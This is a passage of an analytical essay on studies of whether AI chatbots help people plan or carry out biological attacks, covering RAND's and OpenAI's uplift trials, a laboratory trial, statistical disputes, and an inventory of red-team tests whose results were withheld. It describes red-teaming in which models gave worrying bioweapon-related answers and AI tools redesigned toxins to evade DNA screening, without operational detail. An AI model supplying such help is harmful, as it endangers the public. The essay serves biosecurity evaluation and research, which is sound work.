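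News coverage started from this stronger version. According to DailyAI, a technology news site, RAND's press release was titled "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack". The site paraphrased the result as "ChatGPT isn't going to tell you anything you can't already Google", although it noted in the same article that RAND had not named the models. It also quoted the lead researcher, Christopher Mouton, warning that future models might close the knowledge gap.

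People on online forums were sometimes more careful. A moderator replaced the LessWrong post's original title, which was about what RAND believed, because an organisation that large and varied does not hold such specific beliefs. The new title was still too strong because it said RAND had found "no effect", when RAND had found no significant difference. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user who posted under the same title explained that it seemed important to promote the negative result after having shared earlier, more alarming claims. That motive is fair-minded, and it also means that some null results reach a wider audience because they are null.

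Matthew Walsh (2024) published the most detailed public criticism of the study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Walsh argued that RAND's statement about the risk of an attack may have overstated what a study of planning showed. Other objections were that RAND did not name the models, so no one can compare the result with tests of other systems, and that it used a single number to describe a plan. Two plans can get the same low score for different reasons, and knowing those reasons could help defenders. Mouton and colleagues make a similar point in their suggestions for future work. Walsh also praised RAND for letting its teams choose how to reach their goals, which makes the results easier to generalise.

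Walsh observed that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants. That is true, but in RAND's main comparison the teams with AI did slightly worse, so the same gap of 0.22 in a much larger study would be evidence that the models had hindered planning. Adding teams would still be useful because it would narrow the range of plausible effects, and the new average might show that AI helped or hindered.

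Walsh also described the black cell as adept at interpreting academic literature about language models, but RAND's report refers to literature on gain of function. The mistake makes the team's success look like a result of its skill with AI, when RAND attributed it to reading biology literature.

### Would RAND have published a positive result?

RAND's disclosure rule for this study is only partly known, but several facts suggest that RAND would have published at least the main finding if the result had been alarming.

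The strongest evidence against selective publication is that RAND announced the study before releasing its outcome. A preliminary report published on 16 October 2023 set out the method. Its abstract, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, described the operational impact of AI as a subject for future research. Outsiders therefore knew that a comparison was under way and would have noticed if no result had followed. Announcing a study is a weaker commitment than promising to publish whatever the result. The conversations that RAND later quoted took place in August and September, so some of its researchers may have had an idea by October of how the teams were doing.

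RAND was also willing to publicise findings that sounded alarming. *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), a RAND newsletter sent the day after the preliminary report, said that language models could produce "concerning outputs" that might assist in planning an attack. It left open whether these outputs went beyond what was already online. According to DailyAI, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, complained that the preliminary report oversimplified what making a biological weapon takes. An organisation that strongly feared attention hazards would probably have been quieter before it had a controlled result to report.

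The final report includes excerpts from four conversations with the models, which RAND edited to hide how the teams got their answers. The excerpts are weak evidence of what RAND would have done with something worse, because they show only how it treated material it thought added little risk. Mouton and colleagues distinguish between "unfortunate" outputs, which are troubling but mostly repeat public information, and "harmful" ones, which could substantially increase what an attacker can do. They reported finding only unfortunate outputs, and they justified the excerpts partly on the ground that similar material was already available, which would not have been true of a harmful output.

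RAND's general policies also point towards openness. The report refers to a commitment to open publication and lists gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations as its funding. RAND is therefore less likely to have a commercial motive to reassure readers than a company testing its own product. However, AI companies gave RAND secure access to the models on terms that RAND does not describe. There is no evidence that RAND let the companies review the report before publication.

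Casagrande gave a Senate forum a more alarming account of the same experiment while the final report was still unpublished, so any restrictions that applied did not keep that account private. RAND has also since published alarming work by other researchers, such as Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). That paper appeared almost two years later and did not repeat the experiment, so it is better evidence of RAND's general willingness to publish than of its reasons for this decision.

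How much detail RAND would have given about an alarming result is harder to guess. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they had tried to provide enough information for policy discussion without disclosing anything that could help an attacker. They withheld the attack plans, the full chat logs and the names of the models, but published every main team's scores. If the result had been alarming, RAND could have published the same level of detail, or it could have reported that AI helped without saying how much. Any correction for selective publication should probably be small for RAND's headline finding, but the right correction for its numbers is less certain. The limited number of teams and the models' refusals are bigger reasons to be cautious about this study.

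RAND could clear up much of the remaining doubt without revealing anything hazardous. It could disclose when the experts submitted their final scores, whether the AI companies had a right to review the report, and whether anyone had decided before the scores were in what RAND would publish if the teams with AI did better.

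## Checking a reassuring result against later analysis and newer models

Readers who recalculate RAND's main comparison from its published scores get the same null result. Other null results are more fragile, because a different but equally reasonable statistical test can find a significant difference where the first did not. A closer look at the records can also change the explanation for a result. Even a sound finding goes out of date as people move to better models.

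### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published in the same month as RAND's report, also studied planning and knowledge. The participants were 50 experts with doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Everyone had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific, which had also worked on RAND's study, wrote the tasks, and its experts marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

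The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, so refusals cannot explain their result, though they might explain RAND's. The students used the ordinary version, and some spent a lot of time struggling with its safeguards.

On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

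Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what any AI safety test measured and what claims that supports. OpenAI measured what people wrote down. It warned that the gain in completeness might partly reflect longer answers, because chatbots write at length and in detail, while people using a search engine may not record every detail they find.

### The correction for multiple comparisons

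When there is no real effect, a test with the usual threshold of 0.05 gives a false positive about once in 20 times. OpenAI tested five measures for each of five tasks in two groups of people, or 50 tests, not counting totals. If GPT-4 made no difference and the tests were independent, at least one of the 50 would be significant about 92% of the time.

To guard against this, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 50 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.001. OpenAI does not state how many tests it counted, so its threshold may have been somewhat different.

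Critics said that the null result depended on this correction, and OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote. If OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, it would not have needed a correction, and the difference would have been significant. OpenAI does not specify in the footnote which group it means, but it probably means the experts, whose gain was much larger.

There are good arguments against the Bonferroni correction. Total accuracy is the obvious measure of whether people got the tasks right. The correction is also stricter than necessary when tests overlap, and here the same answers were scored for both accuracy and completeness, which probably rise and fall together. Being too strict is a problem in safety research because, as OpenAI itself wrote, missing a danger can be much worse than raising a false alarm. An effect that an ordinary test would detect 80% of the time would pass a threshold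 of 0.001 only about a quarter of the time.

On the other hand, OpenAI does not say that it chose total accuracy as its main measure before seeing the data. With five measures and two groups, it had ten totals to choose from. If GPT-4 had no effect and the totals were independent, at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time, and a researcher could then present that one as the obvious measure. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which count only improvements as evidence and so find uplift more easily than the more common two-sided tests.

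A compromise would be to correct for only the ten totals, with a threshold of 0.005, or for only accuracy in the two groups, with a threshold of 0.025. OpenAI published raw data with the study, so readers can try these alternatives.

The experts with GPT-4 did 0.88 points better whichever threshold a reader prefers. If the footnote does refer to the experts, the 95% interval for that figure can be no wider than from about 0.2 points worse with GPT-4 to about 1.9 points better. On that range, GPT-4 probably improved the experts' performance somewhat, but it may not have.

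Some readers drew a stronger conclusion. A forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, and the newsletter item *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* said GPT-4 posed "negligible additional risk".

Concern about information hazards also made the study less likely to detect an effect. OpenAI limited the number of participants partly because each of them would learn something about creating biological threats. Smaller studies produce more null results, so this precaution can make the public record more reassuring even when nobody withholds anything.

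### The Active Site laboratory trial

The 153-person trial by Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could do the physical work. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it between June and August 2025 with the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests.

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks, so two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, points out that one or two lucky participants can swing a result based on so few successes.

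In a pooled analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any improvement. They decided on this analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. But it makes a very large average benefit unlikely for novices using those models.

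Unlike OpenAI, Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, reasoning that each task tests a distinct skill. On one core task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded (p = 0.059). Among only the people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). A Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks they tested would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125, and this difference would no longer have been significant. A difference in the number of significant results between the two studies would therefore mostly reflect their different statistical conventions.

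The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked within the tasks. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. Someone who gets past an early step has a chance at all the later ones, so a few people with a good start can raise the figures for a series of steps.

The result surprised many specialists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists conducted before the trial. The experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI would complete the core tasks, against 12% without it. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation whose researcher helped lead the trial, reported that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result.

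### What the notebooks showed

Some people took the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which comes only from practice and is hard for a chatbot to convey in text. If so, better chatbots might not help novices much. Others thought the mid-2025 models were not good enough.

In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, presented evidence that the models were part of the problem. The researchers examined the participants' chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on one core task. The task began with a choice that participants could make entirely at a computer, and anyone who chose wrongly could not succeed, however skilled they were at the bench.

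The original coding counted people as having chosen correctly if the right materials were among those they asked for, and many had asked for several alternatives. By that measure, 56 of the 77 people with AI appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task, so it looked as if most of them had known what to do but lacked the skill to do it. The notebooks showed which materials they had used in their last attempt.

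| People in the AI group | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in the trial | 77 | 77 |
| Asked for any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a workable approach | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable approach | 21% | 41% |

Of the 60 people who asked for materials, 48 failed. In their last attempt, 27 used the wrong materials, and another four used the right ones with the wrong method. Under the original coding, 44 of the 48 appear to have failed at the bench, compared with 17 under the new coding. The other 31 could not have succeeded with the approach they used.

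The chatbots had often given wrong advice about this choice. Hong and colleagues had already reported frequent model errors on this task, but the way they coded the results hid how many people then used an approach that could not work.

Suppose a better model had led all 60 people to a workable approach, and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group in the real trial, so the trial would have found a substantial benefit on this task instead of a null result.

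This calculation is probably too generous. People who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench, so the others might not have reached 41% even with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues make a similar point and describe 41% as the highest the rate could be. They also judged each person's choice by their last attempt, so someone who started with a workable approach, failed at the bench and then switched to a bad one would count as having chosen wrongly.

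Uplift also depends on how the control group performed. People without AI faced the same choice of materials, and Hong and colleagues found that both groups asked for the correct ones at similar rates, at least under the original coding. If the internet group also used the wrong materials as often, the chatbots' bad advice did not put the AI group at a disadvantage, but a better model might have given it useful help. The reanalysis is good evidence that lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle, but it does not measure how much uplift a newer model would provide.

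### The Los Alamos pilot and other laboratory studies

There is little public laboratory evidence beyond this trial. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day procedure. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. Three people with o1 and one without it completed the procedure on the first attempt. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

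Participants who failed could try again. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* gives the final totals as four of five with AI and three of five without it. But it also reports that only one more person in the internet group succeeded on the second attempt, for a total of two of five. This apparent error halves the gap between the groups, from 40 percentage points to 20. Either total is hard to interpret because experts helped participants who got stuck.

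The Los Alamos researchers thought their pilot procedure was too easy to reveal uplift, since people without AI mostly managed it, and they recommended choosing one that almost nobody in the control group can complete. In the Active Site trial, however, the core tasks were so hard that almost nobody in either group completed them, which also hid any difference. A task that a moderate share of the control group can complete leaves room for AI to help and gives researchers enough successes to compare.

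Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that the findings of its pilot "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors" for both beneficial and malicious purposes. That description was more worrying than a study of ten participants could support. OpenAI had supplied the models and advice on how they worked, so the pilot is a small counterexample to the idea that only reassuring results reach the public.

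Hong and colleagues also mention earlier laboratory studies by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and describe previous work as rare and either very small or short. No further wet-lab uplift trial appears to have come out between February and early December 2026. That gap is weak evidence that anyone is withholding results, because these trials are slow. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. A team that started a similar trial when the results appeared could easily still be running it.

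### How quickly a null result expires

METR counted four frontier models launched during the Active Site trial. Participants got access to two new models partway through, one of them in the last week. Hong and colleagues published six months after the trial ended. By the time of the reanalysis, most of the models in the trial were well over a year old.

Reassuring results become outdated faster than alarming ones. If one model gives novices dangerous help, a more capable successor probably can too, unless its developer has added better safeguards. A reader made this point in a comment on SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. But a successor might give such help even if the earlier model did not. So even if all studies are equally good and all are published, the record will become too reassuring with age if readers apply it to newer models.

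Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they cope better with badly written questions. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift. But newer models still have weaknesses that matter in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real research decisions and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best agents met only about 41% of the marking criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge, but a novice would probably not know which hint to give.

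Much of the recent evidence comes from tests of AI systems without human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Sequitur Research's test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated laboratory workflow. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. These tests can show that a model has improved at something, but only a comparison between people with and without the model can show uplift. Professional scientists use AI heavily but may get less help from it in the laboratory than elsewhere, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

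The people in a trial become unrepresentative too. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a chatbot, and people with more practice might get more out of the same model. The control group also gets harder to interpret as AI spreads. Active Site had to block the AI summaries in search engines, so its "internet alone" group already had more limited tools than most people use. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners, identifies rapid change in both models and baselines as a threat to the validity of uplift studies.

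SecureBio suggests a cheaper way to keep results current. Researchers could use a trial's records to identify exactly where a model failed to help participants, then build an automated test of the relevant skill and run it on each new model. If scores on such tests tracked uplift in later trials, a few trials could support many automated checks. The November reanalysis was a step towards this, but nobody has yet run the follow-up trial needed to show that better advice leads to more successes.

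METR proposes running a large trial about every six months, with automated tests in between. This assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a trial later finds a problem, which it cannot do for copies that people have already downloaded.

### What outsiders needed in order to disagree

These corrections were possible because researchers released more than their main conclusions. OpenAI disclosed that its null result depended on a correction. The Los Alamos researchers described each attempt, so readers can see that the totals do not add up. If Active Site had announced only that AI made no significant difference, outsiders could not have discovered that 27 people had used the wrong materials.

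Researchers can make later analysis possible without making everything public. OpenAI withheld its full set of tasks and its marking scheme as too hazardous but published the scores, which are what the statistical dispute is about. Hong and colleagues published their analysis plan and code, but their paper does not list the chatbot conversations or notebooks among the public materials. Rodriguez and colleagues still studied them. They had some connection to the trial, since the acknowledgements in Hong and colleagues' paper thank two members of their team. Sharing sensitive records with a second group was enough to change the public understanding of the result.

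All three corrections made the results less reassuring, perhaps partly because of who checked them. SecureBio works to reduce biological risks, so it has good reason to ask why a trial failed to find one. Alarming results can contain the same kinds of mistakes, such as a lucky choice of measure or a badly coded variable, and they need equally determined sceptics. If a developer withholds an alarming result, people who know of it only from rumour or a vague statement about risk cannot tell whether it would have survived the scrutiny the published null results received.

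## Listing tests whose results were withheld or only partly released

Readers can often find out that someone ran a test even if they can't see the results, because researchers mention unpublished work in testimony, interviews and the less prominent parts of other papers. A list of these mentions shows roughly how much evidence is missing and whether it would be worth having.

### How to build the inventory

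The compiler first collects every sign that a test took place, such as an announcement, a grant, a system card, official testimony or a news report, and then looks for a matching publication. The test stays on the list if nothing matches or if the publication leaves out something important. RAND, for example, announced its study in October 2023 and published the results in January 2024, so that study comes off the list.

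For each entry, record which of the five things the publisher held back: the test's existence, the headline finding, the effect size, the methods or the raw material. Copy the stated reason too, and write "none given" if there isn't one. Otherwise it is easy to assume that fear of information hazards explains every gap. A few other details are worth a column:

- Who did see the result. A finding that a company showed only to officials is missing from the public record but may still have influenced policy.
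- Whether the test had a control group.
- Which way the result pointed, if anyone has said.
- The date of the last search, because publishers sometimes release results years later.

Ambiguous leads belong on the list as "possible", separate from the confirmed tests. For example, in the December 2023 Senate statement that discussed RAND's study, Casagrande listed "running controlled experiments" among Gryphon Scientific's work with AI developers, but described only the one with RAND. Gryphon may have run others, or the plural may have been loose wording.

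Testimony can also suggest that a study does not exist. Casagrande complained in the same statement that nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to measure how much AI could help a malicious actor. Gryphon was working with several developers at the time and was well placed to hear of a large unpublished trial, so there probably wasn't one by the end of 2023.

### Gryphon's red-teaming for Anthropic

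In 2023, Anthropic asked Gryphon to red-team its models. Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions covering the stages of developing and using a biological weapon, and asked each at least ten times because a chatbot's answers vary. According to Casagrande, the models answered almost all the questions accurately at least some of the time, and some critical ones nearly every time.

The public therefore has the main finding and an outline of the methods, but not the questions, the answers or the accuracy rates. Casagrande called the statement a summary of "what can be shared publicly", without explaining who set that limit or why.

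Without the rates, "at least sometimes" is hard to interpret. A chatbot that answers a question correctly 30% of the time would get it right at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time would almost always do so. But a beginner, who can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones, would get much less help from the first chatbot than from the second.

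Gryphon also tested versions of the models that simulated those available several months or a year earlier. It asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and the earlier versions did significantly worse. Casagrande inferred that the same study a year earlier would probably have found a low risk. The comparison was large, but it was between models rather than people. Casagrande acknowledged that the red-teaming could not show whether a chatbot was a better source than a search engine or a library.

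### The box at the White House

In April 2023 (the date is from Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*), a visitor went to a government building beside the White House to brief officials on how AI could help people make biological weapons. The visitor brought a small black box holding about a dozen test tubes of ingredients for a dangerous pathogen. The ingredients were not infectious without further laboratory work.

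Two news organisations give different accounts of who did what. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) identifies the visitor as Casagrande and says an AI chatbot supplied the recipe. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a chemistry blog post, quotes more of the article. In this account, the chatbot was Anthropic's Claude, which suggested the pathogen and gave tips on buying the materials. Casagrande asked Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to buy the synthetic DNA, then assembled the box and carried it in.

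The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes a larger role for Esvelt. In its account, he asked OpenAI's ChatGPT for help, filled the test tubes and packed the box, and an unnamed colleague took the box to the meeting.

The two accounts are mostly consistent. The colleague was almost certainly Casagrande, and Esvelt helped supply the contents in both versions. "Assembled" may mean only that Casagrande got the box ready to carry. The accounts are harder to reconcile on which chatbot was used. Casagrande had been testing Claude for Anthropic, and Esvelt could have consulted ChatGPT separately, so the demonstration may have involved both, or one of the accounts may be wrong. In either case there was one box, so an inventory with separate entries for Claude and ChatGPT would count the same demonstration twice.

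Anthropic let Casagrande brief the government freely, so officials heard about the findings 16 months before Bloomberg published its account. Neither the quoted passages nor The New York Times names the pathogen, and the conversations with the chatbots are not public.

The blogger was unimpressed, comparing the synthetic DNA to a raw steak and arguing that university libraries were probably a better source of information for an attacker. The demonstration can't settle that argument, because nobody tried to gather the same materials without a chatbot and the buyer was an MIT professor, whose success is weak evidence of what a novice could do.

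### Transcripts shown to a newspaper

For the same 2026 article, scientists who had tested chatbots showed The New York Times more than a dozen of their conversations. The scientists and the newspaper withheld parts of this evidence, for different reasons.

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company in 2025 and found its answers chilling. The company added some safeguards after the test, which Relman thought insufficient. He asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen and other specifics for fear of inspiring an attack. He also declined to name the chatbot because of a confidentiality agreement with its maker, so readers can't tell which product he tested or whether later tests of it found the same problem. Another scientist, who had received 8,000 words of instructions from a Google tool, asked for anonymity for fear of professional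 reprisal. Esvelt shared conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, but withheld others he considered too dangerous.

The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One of them, Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm, and Google's biologists judged that the Gemini transcripts contained only public information. The companies have an interest in that answer, but it can't be refuted from the transcripts, which don't show what the same people could have found with a search engine.

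The scientists also chose which conversations to share. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 200, someone who held 3,000 conversations would have about 15 to show a journalist, and someone who held 200 would have about one. The article does not give the number of conversations the scientists held, so readers cannot work out how often chatbots give such answers. Esvelt and others worried about giving attackers a road map, but they also hoped that public attention would push companies to make safer products. That hope is a reason to publish alarming conversations and leave out dull ones, whereas a company worried about bad publicity would do the opposite.

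### Llama 4, and developers that disclosed no tests

Meta reportedly ran an uplift trial on its Llama 4 models without publishing the figures, but its model card for the Llama 4 family, *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct* (2025), does not confirm this. In the card, Meta writes that it used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to assess whether the models could meaningfully help malicious actors plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks.

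That description could fit a trial with human participants or a set of exam questions put to the model. Meta mentions no participants or control group in that passage. It also does not report what the tests found or explain why it left the results out. The inventory should therefore list "biological tests of unknown type, no results", with the uplift trial marked as unconfirmed. Because Meta let people download Llama 4, outsiders can at least run their own tests.

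In *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compares what seven developers had disclosed by July 2025. Anthropic had reported more than ten chemical and biological evaluations of Claude 4 Opus, with figures. The institute recorded "no quantitative results" for Llama 4 and found no disclosed biological testing for DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 3 or Zhipu AI's GLM-4.

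These last three models belong on a separate list because nobody outside DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu knew whether there were any results, whereas Meta tested Llama 4 and did not publish what it found. A developer that never tested a model may have been careless, but it has not hidden a finding. Counting these models as cases of withheld alarming results would be guesswork.

Entries like these also go out of date. By August 2025, xAI had published a model card for its next model, the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), in which it names malicious use as one of its two main categories of risk and says that it evaluates its models' behaviour. Meta now publishes dedicated safety reports. One of them, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, covers a selection of the tests in a fuller report on the related Muse Spark model. Someone who finds only the shorter report could mistake a result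 that Meta published elsewhere for one it withheld.

### Microsoft's two-year delay

Publishers can also withhold a result temporarily. Microsoft's DNA-screening project with Twist Bioscience, which is unusually well documented, shows how parts of an alarming result can become public at different times. The project tested software rather than people, so it was not an uplift study.

In autumn 2023, Microsoft researchers found that freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that screening software no longer recognised it. Team members said on a Microsoft Research podcast that they quietly told a few trusted contacts, including some in government. They told DNA suppliers around the world in about July 2024. A preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues), followed in December 2024 with sensitive details removed.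 *Science* published a fuller version, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in October 2025. The public therefore waited over a year for the main finding and another ten months for much of the detail.

In Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, says the team waited until protective measures were widely adopted. He describes ten months of confidential work on the fixes, less than half of the two years. In the podcast, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft recalled that the main screening systems had a fix for the original problem within a week or two, and that the team had expanded its paper within two months. The team then spent one and a half to two years deciding what to include. Much of the delay therefore came from disagreement about disclosure.

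Some experts advised the team to disclose everything so that other researchers could build defences, while others said such information should never be published. When the team submitted a version without the most sensitive details, the journal's reviewers asked it to restore some of them. The fixes were still incomplete when the paper came out. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that the upgraded software caught 72% of the redesigned sequences on average, including nearly all of the most hazardous ones, and that some suppliers did not screen orders at all.

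The team arranged controlled access through a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which holds the redesigned sequences, the screening results for each one and the computer code in three tiers. Researchers apply by stating their identity, affiliation and purpose, and an expert committee reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms, and the initiative gives unsuccessful ones its reasons so they can respond. Microsoft endowed the scheme to run indefinitely, with a provision for releasing material if the risk falls. An inventory should record this as "raw material available on application", since qualified sceptics can still check the work.

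### A test that depended on a secret

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. On 12 December 2024, scientists warned in a 299-page report that releasing them could be catastrophic. Esvelt, a co-author, saw the months before publication as a rare chance to test whether AI could help people discover a threat that was not yet public. After publication, participants could look up the answer, and later models could learn it in training.

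*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes an experiment with twelve people who had graduate training in biology and did not know about an existing report on mirror bacteria. They had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released such bacteria. Esvelt randomly assigned ten of them to use Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search, and the other two to use only web search. An AI model marked the answers out of 100 against a scheme based on the report.

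The people with AI averaged 28.5 and the two without it averaged 43.5, but the difference was not significant. An old magazine article on a related subject scored 36 on the same scheme. The experiment had very little chance of detecting uplift because its control group had only two people. Still, the model often misled its users, who mostly accepted its mistaken first claims.

Esvelt then questioned the same model personally, trying not to give anything away, and its summary scored about 80. A smaller model scored 5 with similar prompting. Esvelt concluded that models may be able to reason about a new threat with someone who already knows of it before they can reveal it to anyone else. If so, developers could get early warning by using informed experts. But Esvelt knew the right answers and acknowledges that the questions may have contained hints.

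Esvelt published the design, scores and marking scheme in March 2025, so little is now missing from this entry. Among the paper's limitations, Esvelt also mentions "an even smaller pilot" by an AI developer that knew about the report in advance, which could lead to another entry. The pilot suggested that another leading model also failed to reveal the threat to experts who did not already know about it. Esvelt does not name the developer or the model, or give any figures. If the developer never published the pilot, then a reassuring result stayed private, and people who search only for alarming results could easily overlook it.

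### Would the withheld evidence hold up?

The table leaves out Esvelt's own mirror-bacteria experiment, which is public, and the models with no disclosed tests.

| Test | What the public lacks | Stated reason | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon's red-teaming for Anthropic | Accuracy rates, full methods, raw material | None given | No |
| White House demonstration | Pathogen and chatbot conversations | Not clear | No |
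| Relman's test | Chatbot's name, pathogen, full conversation | Confidentiality agreement; fear of inspiring an attack | No |
| Esvelt's other chatbot conversations | Some transcripts; total number of conversations | Too dangerous to share | No |
| Llama 4 tests | Findings, effect size, methods, raw material | None given | Unknown |
| Microsoft's screening study | Sequences, individual results and code, except on application | Could help an attacker | Not an uplift study |
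| Developer's mirror-bacteria pilot | Effect size, methods, raw material | None given | Unknown |

The first four alarming entries have no control group, so they would not measure uplift even if published in full. They show that chatbots can produce worrying material, and that experts who read it disagree about how much it would help.

Secrecy can also protect an alarming claim that is wrong. In 2013, researchers announced a new form of botulinum toxin, reportedly the first in over 40 years, without releasing its genetic sequence. The journal would normally have required them to release it, but its editors agreed to withhold it until new treatments were available. In 2016, other laboratories published their finding that a standard antitoxin worked after all. The original claim had been public throughout, so withholding the sequence made the record look more alarming than it should have.

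Microsoft's finding held up better. Twist Bioscience and another large DNA supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the redesigned sequences through their screening software while the project was still secret, and confirmed that the sequences got through. So withheld evidence can be sound if people with the right expertise test it in confidence. Part of the claim still rested on prediction, because the team used computer models to judge whether the redesigned proteins would keep their original structure, and therefore probably their function.

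Withholding data can also make a sound warning less persuasive. In the Microsoft Research podcast, Tessa Alexanian of the biosecurity nonprofit recalled that scientists found even the preprint much more convincing than other papers on AI and biosecurity. Many of those papers contained little data, often because their authors worried about information hazards.

### Tests that left no trace

A list of withheld results will miss any study that nobody has mentioned publicly. In the 1990s, scientists at a US Army laboratory accidentally created a virus strain that resisted a potential treatment. They discussed what to do and destroyed the whole experiment. A search for announcements, grants or papers would not have found it, and it became public only because David Franz, a former commander of the laboratory, described it years later.

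Two people who search separately can estimate how many findable tests they have both missed. Suppose one finds eight tests and the other finds six, with four on both lists. The second searcher found half of the first one's tests, so the second list probably contains about half of all findable tests, which suggests a total of 12. Together they found ten, so about two are missing. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that every test is equally easy to find. It doesn't cover tests that neither person could have found, like the one Franz described.

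The tests that people mention are also not a random sample. A scientist who gets a frightening answer from a chatbot may call a journalist, but few would do so after a dull one, so alarming tests probably look like a larger share of the missing evidence than they are. But people with the most dangerous findings have the most reason to keep quiet. How much an empty list should reassure anyone depends on how likely an alarming study was to leave a trace.

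## Counting the alarming results that were published

If publishers hold back alarming results more often than reassuring ones, few alarming results should be public. Counting the published ones cannot show how many were withheld, but it can test the strongest version of the claim, that alarming results are hardly ever published. They do get published, including in some of the earliest public studies of AI and biological weapons.

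### Early papers without a control group

In 2023, Soice and colleagues asked three small groups of students with no scientific training to see how far chatbots could help them plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that the models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little laboratory training. But Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that no group attempted the task with internet access but no chatbot. Without that comparison, the experiment could not measure uplift.

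A second paper that year, by Gopal and colleagues, had the same gap. People with some knowledge of biology questioned a freely downloadable model about obtaining a dangerous virus and found several, but not all, of the necessary steps. Kevin Esvelt co-authored both papers.

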